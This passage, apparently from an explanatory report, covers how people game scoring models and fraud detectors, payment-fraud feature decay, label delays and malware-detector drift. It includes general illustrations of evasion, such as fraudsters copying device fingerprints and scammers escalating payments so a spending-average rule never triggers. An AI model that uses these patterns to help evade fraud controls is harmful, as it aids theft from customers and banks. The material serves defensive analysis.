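In this model, gaming makes an action less informative only because some people are better at gaming than others. If everyone had the same gaming ability, every action would rise by the same amount, and the designer could subtract it.

Gaming can make a high action better evidence if the people whom the designer wants to reward also find it easiest to raise their actions. Economists call this signalling, and the usual example is a demanding qualification that able students find easier to get. When m is 1, Frankel and Kartik's advice reverses if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to predict, and the best weight is then above the settling point. This might apply to an employer who values the drive to prepare for a test, but it doesn't apply to a fraud team, because the customers it wants to approve are the ones who don't game.

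### Strategic classification and performative prediction

Computer scientists have studied the same problem under two other names. One is strategic classification, which Hardt and three co-authors introduced in 2016. A designer announces a classifier, and each person then changes her features if a better decision is worth more to her than the change costs. The designer anticipates this response when choosing the classifier. The standard version assumes that these changes do not alter anyone's true label, and that the cost of changing each feature is fixed and known to the designer.

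Even when costs are known, finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time as the problem grows. Hardt's group proved this, according to Björkegren and colleagues, and also found an efficient method for certain kinds of cost.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, take a broader view. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it aims to predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it brings about itself:

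PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) defines a model as performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from using it would give the same model. A team that retrains until the model stops changing has found a stable model, but not necessarily an optimal one. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the stable weight is 0.68 and the optimal weight is 0.59.

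Perdomo and colleagues' framework includes strategic classification as a special case and does not require knowing who changes the data or why. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution, and that this distribution shifts smoothly as the model changes. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference between the two approaches is that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data shift, while strategic models make assumptions about what people want.

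Perdomo and colleagues prove conditions under which retraining converges to a stable model with nearly the lowest possible loss. The example with m at 3 shows what happens when the response to a change in the model is too strong. The assumption of a fixed response also fails when gaming a feature gets cheaper, as it did for phishers once certificates became free.

Both theories describe adversarial drift in a form that a designer could in principle predict. Perdomo and colleagues remark that people who ignore performativity see it as unwanted distribution shift and retrain. That treats the change as external, when part of it was a response to the previous version of the model.

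### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

The mathematics does not establish whether real people respond predictably enough for a designer to plan around them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the simulation paper, reports a field experiment on this question with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as lenders do when deciding on small "digital credit" loans, which about 27% of Kenyan adults had at the time. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to the income, intelligence or level of phone activity that the app predicted for them.

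In some weeks participants had no incentive to change anything, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, which showed how easily they could change each one. An extra US cent per text raised the number of texts sent in a week by about 25, but an extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. People also differed in how easily they could game the system, as Frankel and Kartik's model requires. The researchers estimated that gaming was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th.

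The researchers then built two kinds of scoring rule. The standard kind used LASSO, a regression that keeps only the most useful features, in this case three. The "strategy-robust" kind allowed for how far each person would shift each behaviour in response to the rule's own weights. For predicted income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on texts sent by 73%, because texts were much easier to change. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts.

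In the last stage, participants received messages offering up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) in dollars.

| Prediction | Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
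|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Standard | $3.24 | $3.87 |
| Income | Robust | $3.23 | $3.66 |
| All three outcomes | Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| All three outcomes | Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rules' error by 23% across the three outcomes. The reported increase for the robust rules is 8%, but that is relative to the standard rules' error when the formula was hidden, $4.00. Relative to the robust rules' own error when the formula was hidden, $3.80, the increase is 13%. The 2025 version gives increases of 23% for the standard rules and 9.3% for the robust rules, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so the true increase for the robust rules could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

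The result for income alone is weaker because it compares only 91 weekly observations with 74. Phone use also predicted income poorly to begin with. A regression on 12 phone behaviours explained 2.4% of the variation, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The experiment is therefore better evidence that anticipating gaming limits the damage than that it preserves a valuable signal.

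People who did not see the formula often guessed wrong. The standard income rule rewarded calls and penalised texts, but participants who knew only that they should act like high earners made about seven fewer calls and sent 14 more texts. Those who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the pattern suggests that secrecy protects a rule, at least when people have only one week to guess it.

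Few organisations could run an experiment like this to find out how hard each feature is to game. Asking people is cheaper but less accurate. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports that calls were about 14 times as hard to change as texts in the experiment, but only 1.4 times as hard according to answers to hypothetical questions. Even so, the researchers' model predicts that an income rule using the survey answers would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the experimental estimates brought. For intelligence, it predicts no improvement from the survey answers.

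### Does the argument hold for fraud?

The participants in Nairobi were honest people playing a game with a capped reward. In fraud, fraudsters do nearly all the gaming. Most honest customers don't know that a recognised-device flag exists, whereas fraudsters have a strong incentive to acquire it. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, natural action and gaming ability are negatively correlated. They expect the same correlation with fake reviews, because sellers who buy them may also cut corners on their products.

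The gain from commitment can then be much larger than 9%. In an extreme case they describe, with a correlation close to −1, the settling point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best weight is almost perfect.

Suppose that in the invented shop a successful fraud is worth $100 to the fraudster, a copied fingerprint costs $50, and reviewers recognise every fraud they see. As at the start, 90 of the 100 frauds come from unrecognised devices. The shop can review payments in two ways, each requiring between 1,690 and 1,760 reviews per 10,000 payments.

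| Unflagged payments reviewed | Flagged payments reviewed | What the flag is worth to a fraudster | Frauds caught at first | Frauds caught after fraudsters respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | $70 | 73 | 10 |
| 50% | 13% | $37 | 46 | 46 |

The steeper policy looks much better on existing data. But it makes the flag worth more to fraudsters than a copied fingerprint costs, so every fraudster without a recognised device buys one. The flatter policy catches fewer frauds at first but keeps catching them, because a copied fingerprint costs more than the flag is worth.

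This result depends on the amounts at stake. The flag is worth $370 to a fraudster who expects to steal $1,000, even under the flatter policy, so he will buy the fingerprint. Underweighting a feature can protect it from small-scale fraud, but large thefts would need a separate rule.

In the shop, the response is also abrupt. No fraudster games the flag until it is worth $50, and then they all do, whereas in the linear model a slightly higher weight draws slightly more gaming. The shop therefore lacks the smoothness that Perdomo and colleagues rely on. Sharing methods makes this worse. If one fraudster learns to copy fingerprints for $30 and sells the service to the rest, the flatter policy catches 13 frauds instead of 46, although the shop has not changed its weights. A team that commits to a low weight therefore has to keep monitoring the cost of gaming.

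Such an attack can be sudden. Björkegren and colleagues retell a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying which loans a digital lender approved, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Refitting the model could not have prevented the theft, because the lender had no examples of the fraud to learn from until the money was gone.

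Fraudsters can also leave, which people in Frankel and Kartik's model cannot do. Suppose a fraudster without a recognised device could expect a profit of $45 at another shop. Under the steeper policy, his best option is to buy a fingerprint and succeed 90% of the time, for an expected profit of $40, so he goes elsewhere. Under the flatter policy he can expect $50 without a fingerprint, so he stays. The ten fraudsters who have recognised devices stay under either policy, because they can expect at least $87. The shop therefore has 100 fraud attempts under the flatter policy, which underweights the flag to keep it informative, and 54 of them succeed. Under the steeper policy it has ten attempts, of which nine succeed.

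If fraudsters can easily switch to another target, a single shop therefore has good reason to rely heavily on the flag while it works. But if every shop does so, the other targets are no easier, and buying a fingerprint is again the fraudsters' best option.

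## What happens to features in payment fraud?

A payment detector uses many features besides a recognised-device flag. A card payment itself carries only the merchant, the cardholder, the amount, the date and the time, and for online purchases usually something about the device and its location. The detector adds aggregates, which are features it computes from the customer's earlier payments. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner used. Its aggregates include the customer's average spending, usual number of payments per day and place of last purchase.

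Aggregates let the detector compare a payment with the customer's own habits, since a $900 payment may be ordinary for one person and alarming for another. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of a rule that assigns a fraud score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on a different continent, even if neither place is suspicious by itself.

How these features fail depends on the kind of fraud. In account takeover, a criminal gets control of someone else's account. With a synthetic identity, the criminal opens an account in the name of a person who doesn't exist. In an authorised scam, the criminal persuades customers to make the payment themselves. The one-time passcode in the table is a code the bank sends to a customer's phone to confirm a payment.

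| Feature | Account takeover | Synthetic identity | Authorised scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised device | Wrong if the thief copies a fingerprint or enrols his own phone | Correct, but the device is the fraudster's | Correct, but the payment is still a fraud |
| One-time passcode entered | Proves only that someone had the code | Proves that the fraudster approved the payment | Proves that the victim approved the payment |
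| Account age | Correct, but the thief has taken over an old account | Correct, but the fraudster has waited | Correct, but long-standing customers fall for scams too |
| Difference from past spending | Often still useful | Compares the fraudster with himself | Shrinks as scam payments enter the average |

Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles the banking industry's figures. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, fell 5% to £703 million. Losses from authorised scams rose 19% to £576 million, close to their 2021 peak of £583 million. These scams made up 6% of cases but 45% of the money lost.

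Fraud losses in Ireland rose 27% to €179 million in 2025, although the number of fraudulent payments barely increased, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). About one payment in 10,000 was fraudulent, a hundredth of the rate in the invented shop. Fraudsters who changed their methods could therefore shift a feature's overall frequency by at most 0.01 percentage points.

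### Account takeover

UK losses from card account takeover fell 10% to £37.8 million in 2025. Losses from remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into a bank account online, by phone or through an app and transfers money out, fell 27% to £104.4 million.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues) describes two ways of stealing from an online bank account. In the first, the attacker steals the customer's login details and uses them on his own device, so the device and location may give him away. In the second, he hijacks a payment the customer is making on her own device and redirects it to an account he controls. The device flag then correctly identifies the device as hers, and the main sign of fraud is the account that receives the money.

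A one-time passcode should show that the cardholder approved a payment. UK Finance reports that criminals still trick people into revealing these codes and then use them for a single purchase or to register the victim's card in a digital wallet. Registering the card can make a detector's features misleading for longer. If the detector treats an enrolled wallet as a recognised device, one stolen code can make every later payment from the criminal's phone look like the customer's own.

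Past spending stays more reliable as a feature, because a thief who takes over an account does not automatically know the customer's habits. Paladini and colleagues describe attackers who infect the customer's device, watch how she spends and imitate it. But imitation limits how much they can steal at a time, to about $60 if that is what she usually spends.

UK card fraud has moved towards smaller thefts. In remote purchase fraud, which uses stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post, the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. UK Finance credits extra authentication with reducing the loss per case, and faster blocking of stolen cards could have the same effect. Whatever the cause, a detector that learned in 2016 to look for large amounts would probably miss more fraud today.

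The delivery address can also fail as a fraud signal. UK Finance describes criminals who advertise discounted goods on fake social media profiles. When someone orders, the criminal uses stolen card details to buy the item from a genuine shop and keeps the buyer's money. If the shop sends the goods straight to the buyer, the delivery address belongs to an honest person and may have a long, clean history.

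### Synthetic identities

Fraudsters often build a synthetic identity from real and invented details. They may open an account under this identity and use it normally for months before spending up to its limit and disappearing.

When a fraudster opens an account, the name, date of birth and documents on the application are the first features to fail, because they no longer show that a real person is applying. Many of the later features are accurate. The device belongs to the account holder, the account holder entered the passcode, and the account is as old as it appears. These features stop predicting honesty because the account holder is the fraudster.

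Aggregates are also less useful here than in an account takeover, because the account has no honest history to compare new activity with. A sudden expensive purchase may still stand out after months of small ones, but the fraudster can increase his spending gradually.

Losses from synthetic identities are hard to measure. The nearest category in UK Finance's figures is third-party application fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen or fake documents to open a card account in someone else's name. Those losses fell 17% to £16.1 million in 2025. But when the account holder is invented, there is no real person to report the fraud, and the lender may write off the unpaid balance as ordinary bad debt. The fall is therefore weak evidence that synthetic identities are becoming rarer. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection products, claim in a foreword to UK Finance's report that synthetic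 identities help fraudsters get past identity checks, but give no count.

### Scams in which the customer pays

UK Finance divides authorised scams into two groups. In "malicious redirection", the customer means to pay someone genuine but sends the money to a criminal. She might receive false account details for the solicitor handling her house purchase. Banks can catch some of these scams with confirmation of payee, which compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account.

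In "malicious payee" scams, the money goes to the person or company the customer intended to pay, such as a seller who never sends the goods or the operator of a fake investment. The name check correctly finds a match, but a match no longer indicates that the payment is safe.

Redirection scams accounted for over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from malicious payee scams rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Criminals learning to avoid the name check would produce this pattern, but the figures do not establish that this was the cause. UK Finance points out that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases it counted in 2025 probably began earlier, but it doubts that this explains the whole increase.

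The amount of a payment has also become a weaker warning sign. UK Finance says investment scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual. The ratios between its totals for losses, payments and cases show how scams have changed.

| Type of scam | Payments per case, 2020 | Payments per case, 2025 | Average payment, 2020 | Average payment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1.3 | 1.5 | £475 | £449 |
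| Investment | 2.4 | 3.8 | £5,490 | £3,870 |
| Romance | 5.7 | 9.7 | £1,350 | £637 |
| All authorised scams | 1.6 | 2.1 | £1,720 | £1,110 |

In all three types, victims now make more payments, and each payment is smaller on average. Scammers may be asking for less at a time to avoid attention. But UK Finance counts only cases in which someone lost money, so the average would also fall if banks had become better at stopping large payments. Either way, the payments that get through are harder to recognise by their size.

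A series of payments can also distort the aggregates. Suppose a bank stops any transfer that is more than five times the customer's average over her last ten transfers, all of which were for £100. If a scammer asked for £1,800 straight away, the bank would stop the transfer. But if he asks for £400, then £600, £850, £1,200 and finally £1,800, all five payments go through, because each one raises the average for the next. The average has reached £365 before the last payment, which brings the total he has taken to £4,850. The average now partly reflects the scammer's requests rather than the customer's own habits.

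Some newer scams don't fit neatly into the authorised or the unauthorised category. Open Banking (2026), the UK body that sets standards for payments started through other firms' apps, reports that banks find it increasingly unclear when a victim loses control of her account. The evidence is anecdotal, but it matters to anyone who trains separate detectors for takeovers and scams, because the same case could belong to either.

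### Why textbook attacks fit card fraud badly

Criminals can commit all of these frauds without calculating anything about the detector. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study deliberate attacks on models, usually assume that the attacker does make such calculations. In a typical evasion attack, the attacker starts with a case that the model classifies correctly and searches for the smallest change to its features that changes the classification. Researchers developed many of these attacks on images, where an attacker can alter any pixel and may be able to test thousands of versions.

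Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, explain why this is a poor model of card fraud. Every attempt needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money, and the bank may block the card afterwards. The fraudster can choose the amount and time of a transaction, but aggregate features also depend on the customer's earlier transactions. He cannot see other features, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular payment terminal.

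Some combinations of features are impossible to produce. Suppose an attack program outputs a $500 payment on a card whose last five payments, including this one, average $60. Even if the other four payments were $0, the average would be $100, so no real payment can exploit the weakness the program found in the model.

The fraudster also gets poor feedback. A bank may approve a payment and block the card later, after an investigator has reviewed the payment, so he cannot conclude from an approval that he has fooled the system. Meanwhile, the bank may retrain its detector, and what he learned from earlier attempts may no longer apply. Lunghi and colleagues note that researchers studying these attacks commonly assume that attackers work too fast for such changes to matter. That assumption is doubtful when cards are limited and feedback is slow.

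With an unlimited supply of cards, a fraudster could use each one once and finish before the detector changed. Lunghi and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but leave open how many cards would make the threat serious. Stolen card details are common. In 2025 UK Finance's intelligence unit passed 2.8 million compromised card numbers to the banks that had issued them. Many separate criminals presumably held those numbers, so the total does not show that any one of them had enough for a systematic attack. But if a group shared its results, each member could use fewer cards.

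Lunghi and colleagues warn that underestimating this threat may leave a bank defenceless against a capable attacker, while overestimating it may lead the bank to give up accuracy every day to guard against an attack that never comes. A robustness test that lets a program change every feature freely is also misleading about which features are fragile, because it treats a customer's spending history as no harder to change than the amount of the next payment.

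### When honest customers or the shop change

Honest customers can also change what a feature means, as they did in the invented shop by buying new phones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues mention holidays, when people buy more things and different ones. AI shopping agents, programs that browse and buy on a customer's behalf, could have a larger effect. Shops have had reason to distrust automated purchases because criminals use software to test stolen cards in bulk, but now some honest customers use software to buy things too.

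Suppose a shop again has 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Half of the fraudulent payments are automated, but only 1% of the honest ones are. Then agents become popular, and the automated share of honest payments rises to 10%, while the fraudsters behave as before.

| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Automated payments, as a share of all payments | 1.5% | 10.4% |
| Fraud among automated payments | 33.6% | 4.8% |
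| Fraud among other payments | 0.51% | 0.56% |
| Likelihood ratio of automation | 50 | 5 |

If the shop keeps reviewing every automated payment, it now has to check 1,040 payments instead of 149 to find the same 50 frauds. If it retrains the detector and reviews only payments with a fraud risk above 5%, it will stop reviewing automated payments and miss all 50.

This change is much easier to see than the fraudsters' move to recognised devices, because honest customers make 99% of the payments. It shows up clearly in the totals before labels arrive.

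Agents can also make other features inaccurate. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, the shop may see the servers' device and location instead of the customer's. Thousands of customers could then appear to share one device, which would normally be suspicious. The shop could ask the agent to prove which customer authorised it. Reliable proof would show who is buying, but not that the purchase is safe, because a customer can still send an agent to a fraudulent seller.

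The shop's own staff can also change what a feature means. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, 2021) points out that a new fraud check at login changes which frauds reach the payment detector. If a login check in the original invented shop stops 72 of the 90 frauds from unrecognised devices, only 28 frauds reach the payment stage, and ten of them have the recognised-device flag. The flag's likelihood ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.40, so the flag is weaker evidence that a payment is honest, although neither customers nor fraudsters have changed their behaviour. The fraud rate among payments with the flag is still 0.11%.

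Tax and colleagues want methods that can tell changes to a website from new attacks. They expect fraudsters' changes to be mostly gradual, because fraudsters repeat what works more often and slowly abandon what doesn't. Fraudsters also sometimes retry old methods to see whether they are still blocked. Website changes tend to be sudden, because they take effect when the company releases new code. An alarm that treated every sudden shift as an attack would go off with each release and send investigators many harmless payments.

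Timing is an imperfect guide, however. Tax and colleagues note that companies often test a change on a fraction of their users first, so its effect on the data may build up in stages. Fraud can also change suddenly, for instance when someone starts selling copied fingerprints to other fraudsters.

A trial of this kind is a better test than timing alone because the company can compare users who have the new version with those who still have the old one. If a feature changes equally in both groups, the new version is probably not responsible. If it changes only among users of the new version, that version is probably the cause, but the company still has to check whether fraudsters are exploiting a weakness in it.

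### Why fraud labels are poor evidence of the change

A team needs reliable labels to compare the fraud rate for each feature value before and after a suspected change. Mao and colleagues describe three sources of labels. Human reviewers usually decide within minutes or hours, and their rejections are fairly reliable signs of fraud. A disputed card charge can take weeks or months to reach the merchant. An automatic rejection provides a label almost immediately, but that label is only the system's prediction unless a customer complains and someone investigates.

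Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how a week's delay in labels affects fraud detection. They used records of online card payments in Europe, including more than 54 million from 2014 and 2015, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. One detector had complete labels for the previous week, which no real bank would have. On average, 30 of the 100 cards it picked each day were fraudulent. Another detector, trained on a similar amount of data that was a week older, averaged 25. In a smaller set of payments from 2013 and early 2014, the figures were 25 and 21. Payment patterns had therefore changed enough within a week to make detection worse, but the comparison does not show which features had changed or whether fraudsters were responsible.

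Some fraudulent payments are labelled genuine before anyone reports them. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, a payment counts as genuine if nobody disputes it within a certain time, such as a month. That may work for stolen cards, whose owners can find a strange charge on their statements, but it works badly for investment scams, whose victims may believe for years that their money is growing. Under the UK's reimbursement rules, scam victims have 13 months from the payment to make a claim, so a bank that trains on month-old data will have labelled some of these payments genuine long before the deadline. If the fraudster uses a synthetic identity, there may be no victim to dispute the payment.

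Such errors can make a growing problem appear to shrink. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 transfers to new payees are scams, and victims report 60 of them within a month. A detector trained on these labels will estimate the risk at 0.6% instead of 1%. If scammers then turn to slower schemes, so that victims report only 30 within a month, the estimate will fall to 0.3% after retraining, although 1% of these transfers are still scams.

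Investigators provide the fastest reliable labels, but they mostly check what the detector has already picked out. In the 2014–15 data, they checked only 100 cards a day, while there were about 180,000 payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one detector only on the labels from these checks. It was good at choosing cards to investigate, as 32 of the 100 it chose were fraudulent, but it was the worst at ranking all payments. It scored a randomly chosen fraud higher than a randomly chosen honest payment 87% of the time, compared with 94% for the detector trained on week-old labels and 96% for the one trained on complete recent labels. Investigators' labels therefore help find more fraud of the kind they check, but they give a distorted picture of how features relate to fraud among all payments.

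The usual correction for such a skewed sample gives less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected. Here it reduced the number of fraudulent cards detected from 32 to 26. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this happened because the payments most likely to be selected are also the most likely to be frauds, so the correction reduced the influence of the most important cases. The same correction worked when they drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

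Weighting cannot make up for a group of payments that nobody checks. In the invented shop, reviewers who saw only unflagged payments found 30 frauds instead of 90 after the fraudsters moved to recognised devices. The shop might have concluded that fraud was falling.

Declined payments cause the opposite problem. If the shop had automatically declined all unflagged payments, it would eventually have learned from disputes that fraud was rising among flagged ones, but not that the risk among unflagged ones had dropped from 8.3% to 2.9%. It would therefore have kept turning away 990 honest customers to stop 30 frauds.

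Tax and colleagues describe the common remedy of approving a small random share of payments whatever their score. These payments form a control group whose labels do not depend on the detector's choices. If the shop approved 5% of its unflagged payments this way, it would expect four or five frauds among 54 payments before the fraudsters moved, and one or two among 51 afterwards. Finding two would be unremarkable in either case, so the shop could not tell whether anything had changed. A shop with a million payments would expect about 450 frauds before and 150 after. That difference would be clear, but the shop would have to let those frauds through to see it.

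## Which features change, and how much do detectors lose?

Most published measurements of how single features change come from collections of programs with known dates, because malware is easier to study than payment fraud. A researcher can take a program file from 2015, compute any feature from it and check whether today's antivirus products flag it. Banks keep their payment records confidential, so outsiders can rarely follow one payment feature for years.

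*TESSERACT* (2018), which proposes rules for testing malware detectors over time, explains that researchers need large datasets with a date for every program and must know how common malware really is. Android research has both, and *TESSERACT* estimates that about 10% of apps are malware. *LAMDA* (2025) presents a newer Android dataset designed to track how the frequency and importance of features change over the years.

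### New features or changes in old ones?

New programs often have features that no earlier program had, such as the name of a new code library. If a detector gets worse because it ignores these, its owners need to keep extending its list of features. If it gets worse because the features it already uses have shifted, retraining on the same list should be enough. *Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested which of these causes matters more.

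The dataset contained about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. The dataset excluded apps flagged by one to three engines, which are probably the hardest to classify. Each feature recorded whether an app contained a particular piece of text, such as a permission, a web address or the name of a system function.

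Chen and colleagues trained one detector on the first three months of apps and never updated it. They retrained a second every month on the latest three months, but kept the 20,000 features they had selected in early 2015. They retrained a third on the same schedule and also selected a new set of 20,000 features each month. They compared the detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

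The detector without updates got worse over time. The two retrained detectors performed almost identically, and in the later years the one with the old features did slightly better. The result was the same with a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other types of model.

This is surprising, because the features had changed so much. The collection contained about 100,000 distinct features after three months and 3.6 million by the end of 2021. By then, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still occurred in any recent app. The detector that could select new features gave them, on average, 13 times the weight of the ones it had dropped, but this did not improve its performance.

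Chen and colleagues suggest that new behaviour is visible in existing features. For example, a new kind of ransomware (malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) might use an unfamiliar encryption library. A detector that has no feature for that library can still learn from the number of files the program overwrites.

They repeated the test on 1.5 million labelled Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, taken from the public EMBER dataset. Again, adding new features made almost no difference. The F1 of the detector without updates fell by 17% at the start of 2018, partly because EMBER's creators had deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 data.

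New features did help one detector, DroidEvolver. This Android malware detector retrains on its own predictions as if they were labels, and many of those predictions are wrong. When Chen and colleagues gave it correct labels instead, the new features made almost no difference.

### Did the old features change their meaning?

Chen and colleagues call the dominant cause "data-space drift", meaning any shift in the distribution of data over a fixed list of features. This includes changes in P(x) and in P(y|x). In the invented shop, both a doubling of payments from unrecognised devices and fraudsters' move to recognised ones would count. The researchers kept malware at one in ten Android apps throughout, so a rise in the amount of malware cannot explain the Android result, but a change in P(x) or P(y|x) still could.

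A detector can start making more mistakes even when every feature means what it always did. A detector with correct probabilities would stay correct if only P(x) changed, but real detectors have poor estimates for combinations of features they have rarely seen, and those combinations can become common. Retraining corrects both poor estimates and outdated meanings, so an improvement after retraining doesn't show which of the two caused the mistakes.

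*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tries to separate changes in the features from changes in their relation to fraud, using a fraud dataset divided into periods. It trains a classifier to predict whether a case comes from the training period or a later one, first from the features alone and then from the features and the fraud label together. If adding the label improves the predictions, the relation between features and fraud has changed. The label did not improve them in this dataset. A fraud detector trained on the first period also showed no significant loss in later ones, although the features' distributions and the fraud rate had both changed.

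That is some evidence that fraud features can keep their meaning, but this kind of test can easily miss a change when fraud is rare. In the invented shop, a classifier would identify the right period for 50.3% of payments whether it was given only the flag or the label as well, even though the flag's meaning had changed. The fraud rate in the dataset was between 3% and 4.4%, so a change would be easier to detect there than in the shop, but still hard.

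*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether a shift in P(x) or in P(y|x) has caused a large loss of accuracy in any subgroup of cases, and then which features are enough to explain the loss. This could find a problem that an average over all cases hides. Chen and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of shift, so their study shows that old features matter most but not how many of them changed their meaning.

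### Two malware families behind most of the loss

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, also published in 2023, Chow, Kan and colleagues studied which families make an ageing detector fail. They used Android apps from 2014 to 2018 and focused on the five largest of 177 families.

Their method compares an ordinary detector with one that is also trained on newer apps. They trained the ordinary detector on the first six months of data. For each later month, they split that month's apps in half and trained a second detector, the "oracle", on the original six months plus one half. They then tested both detectors on the other half. If the oracle did much better, that month contained something a detector could not learn from the first six months.

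The gap widened most sharply in months 25, 31 and 52. In month 25, the oracle's advantage came from the Airpush malware family. In the other two months, it came from Airpush and Dnotua, a family absent from the original training data. A second oracle, trained on the new month's malware but not its harmless apps, did nearly as well. Changes in harmless apps therefore contributed little to the loss.

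Chow and colleagues also looked at which features the oracles relied on to catch apps that the ordinary detector had missed.

| Feature | Harmless apps with it | All malware with it | Family's apps with it | Weight in ordinary detector | Weight in oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| startService (Dnotua) | 6.1% | 23.0% | 88.0% | 0.6 | 34.0 |
| googletagmanager.com (Dnotua) | 39.2% | 37.2% | 88.6% | 0.7 | 41.7 |
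| market.android.com (Airpush) | 0.7% | 7.4% | 51.5% | 1.0 | 86.4 |

None of these features is malicious in itself. An app calls startService to run something in the background, and Google Tag Manager is a legitimate tool for tracking and advertising. The ordinary detector had access to all of these features but gave them almost no weight. It could have recognised the new malware by features it already had, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding.

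A new malware family can change what a feature indicates without anyone altering an existing program. Suppose that 10% of malware used startService before Dnotua appeared, against 6.1% of harmless apps, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If Dnotua came to make up half of all malware, while harmless apps and older malware stayed the same, about 49% of malware would use startService and the ratio would be 8.

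Google Tag Manager was about as common in harmless apps as in malware across the whole dataset, so an analyst who looked only at the totals would have discarded it as a feature. But it was useful for detecting Dnotua, a malware family that used it more than twice as often as harmless apps did.

Families that were present from the start differed in how much they changed. Chow and colleagues trained a detector on each family's early samples and tested it on that family's later ones. These detectors caught all the later Revmob apps and 84% of the Dowgin apps, but only 51% of Airpush and 37% of Kuguo. The Kuguo result is odd because the detector trained on early Dowgin apps caught 94% of the later Kuguo apps. Kuguo may have come to resemble Dowgin, or its early samples may have been unrepresentative.

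How much a feature changes also depends on its type. *McNdroid* (2026) measured year-to-year changes in the features of 20 Android malware families. Dynamic features, which record what an app does when it runs, were the most stable. Static features, which researchers read from the app's file without running it, were also fairly stable, while features computed from graphs varied most. But the measurement covered only malware and averaged over all features, so it doesn't show which features still separated malware from harmless apps.

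### Changes that no attacker made

*Transcending Transcend* (2020), which introduced the dataset that Chow and colleagues used, attributes malware drift to malware authors trying to avoid detection for profit. That is plausible, but Chow and colleagues' results don't show that Dnotua's authors were reacting to a detector. They may simply have written a new kind of malware. Chow and colleagues also warn that a family's apparent rise can result from how the apps were collected.

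Collection dates alone can reverse what a feature indicates. Android apps called a function named getDeviceId to identify the phone until Android 8.0 phased it out in 2017. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022), a detector trained on malware from after 2018 and harmless apps from before 2012 treated getDeviceId as a sign of a harmless app. With different collection dates, getDeviceId was among the main signs of malware. Functions that had been phased out generally indicated whichever class had the older samples, so the detector had partly learned to tell old apps from new ones.

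Harmless and malicious apps also start using new functions at different times. *MaMaDroid* (2017) found that harmless apps seemed to be one to two years ahead of malware in how they used certain system functions. During that gap, a new function would suggest that an app is harmless. It would lose this meaning once malware caught up, even if malware writers were only updating their tools.

### A score for features that keep their direction

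*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number for how well features have kept their meaning. It is based on whether each feature goes with the same class in the next batch of programs as it did in the training data.

A feature's score is the share of all possible pairs of a malicious and a harmless program in which the malicious one has the higher value, with ties counting as half. A score above 0.5 means that malware tends to have higher values than harmless programs, and a score below 0.5 means that it tends to have lower ones. For a yes-or-no feature, the score is 0.5 plus half of the feature's frequency in malware minus its frequency in harmless programs. If 40% of malware and 5% of harmless apps send text messages, the score for that feature is 0.675.

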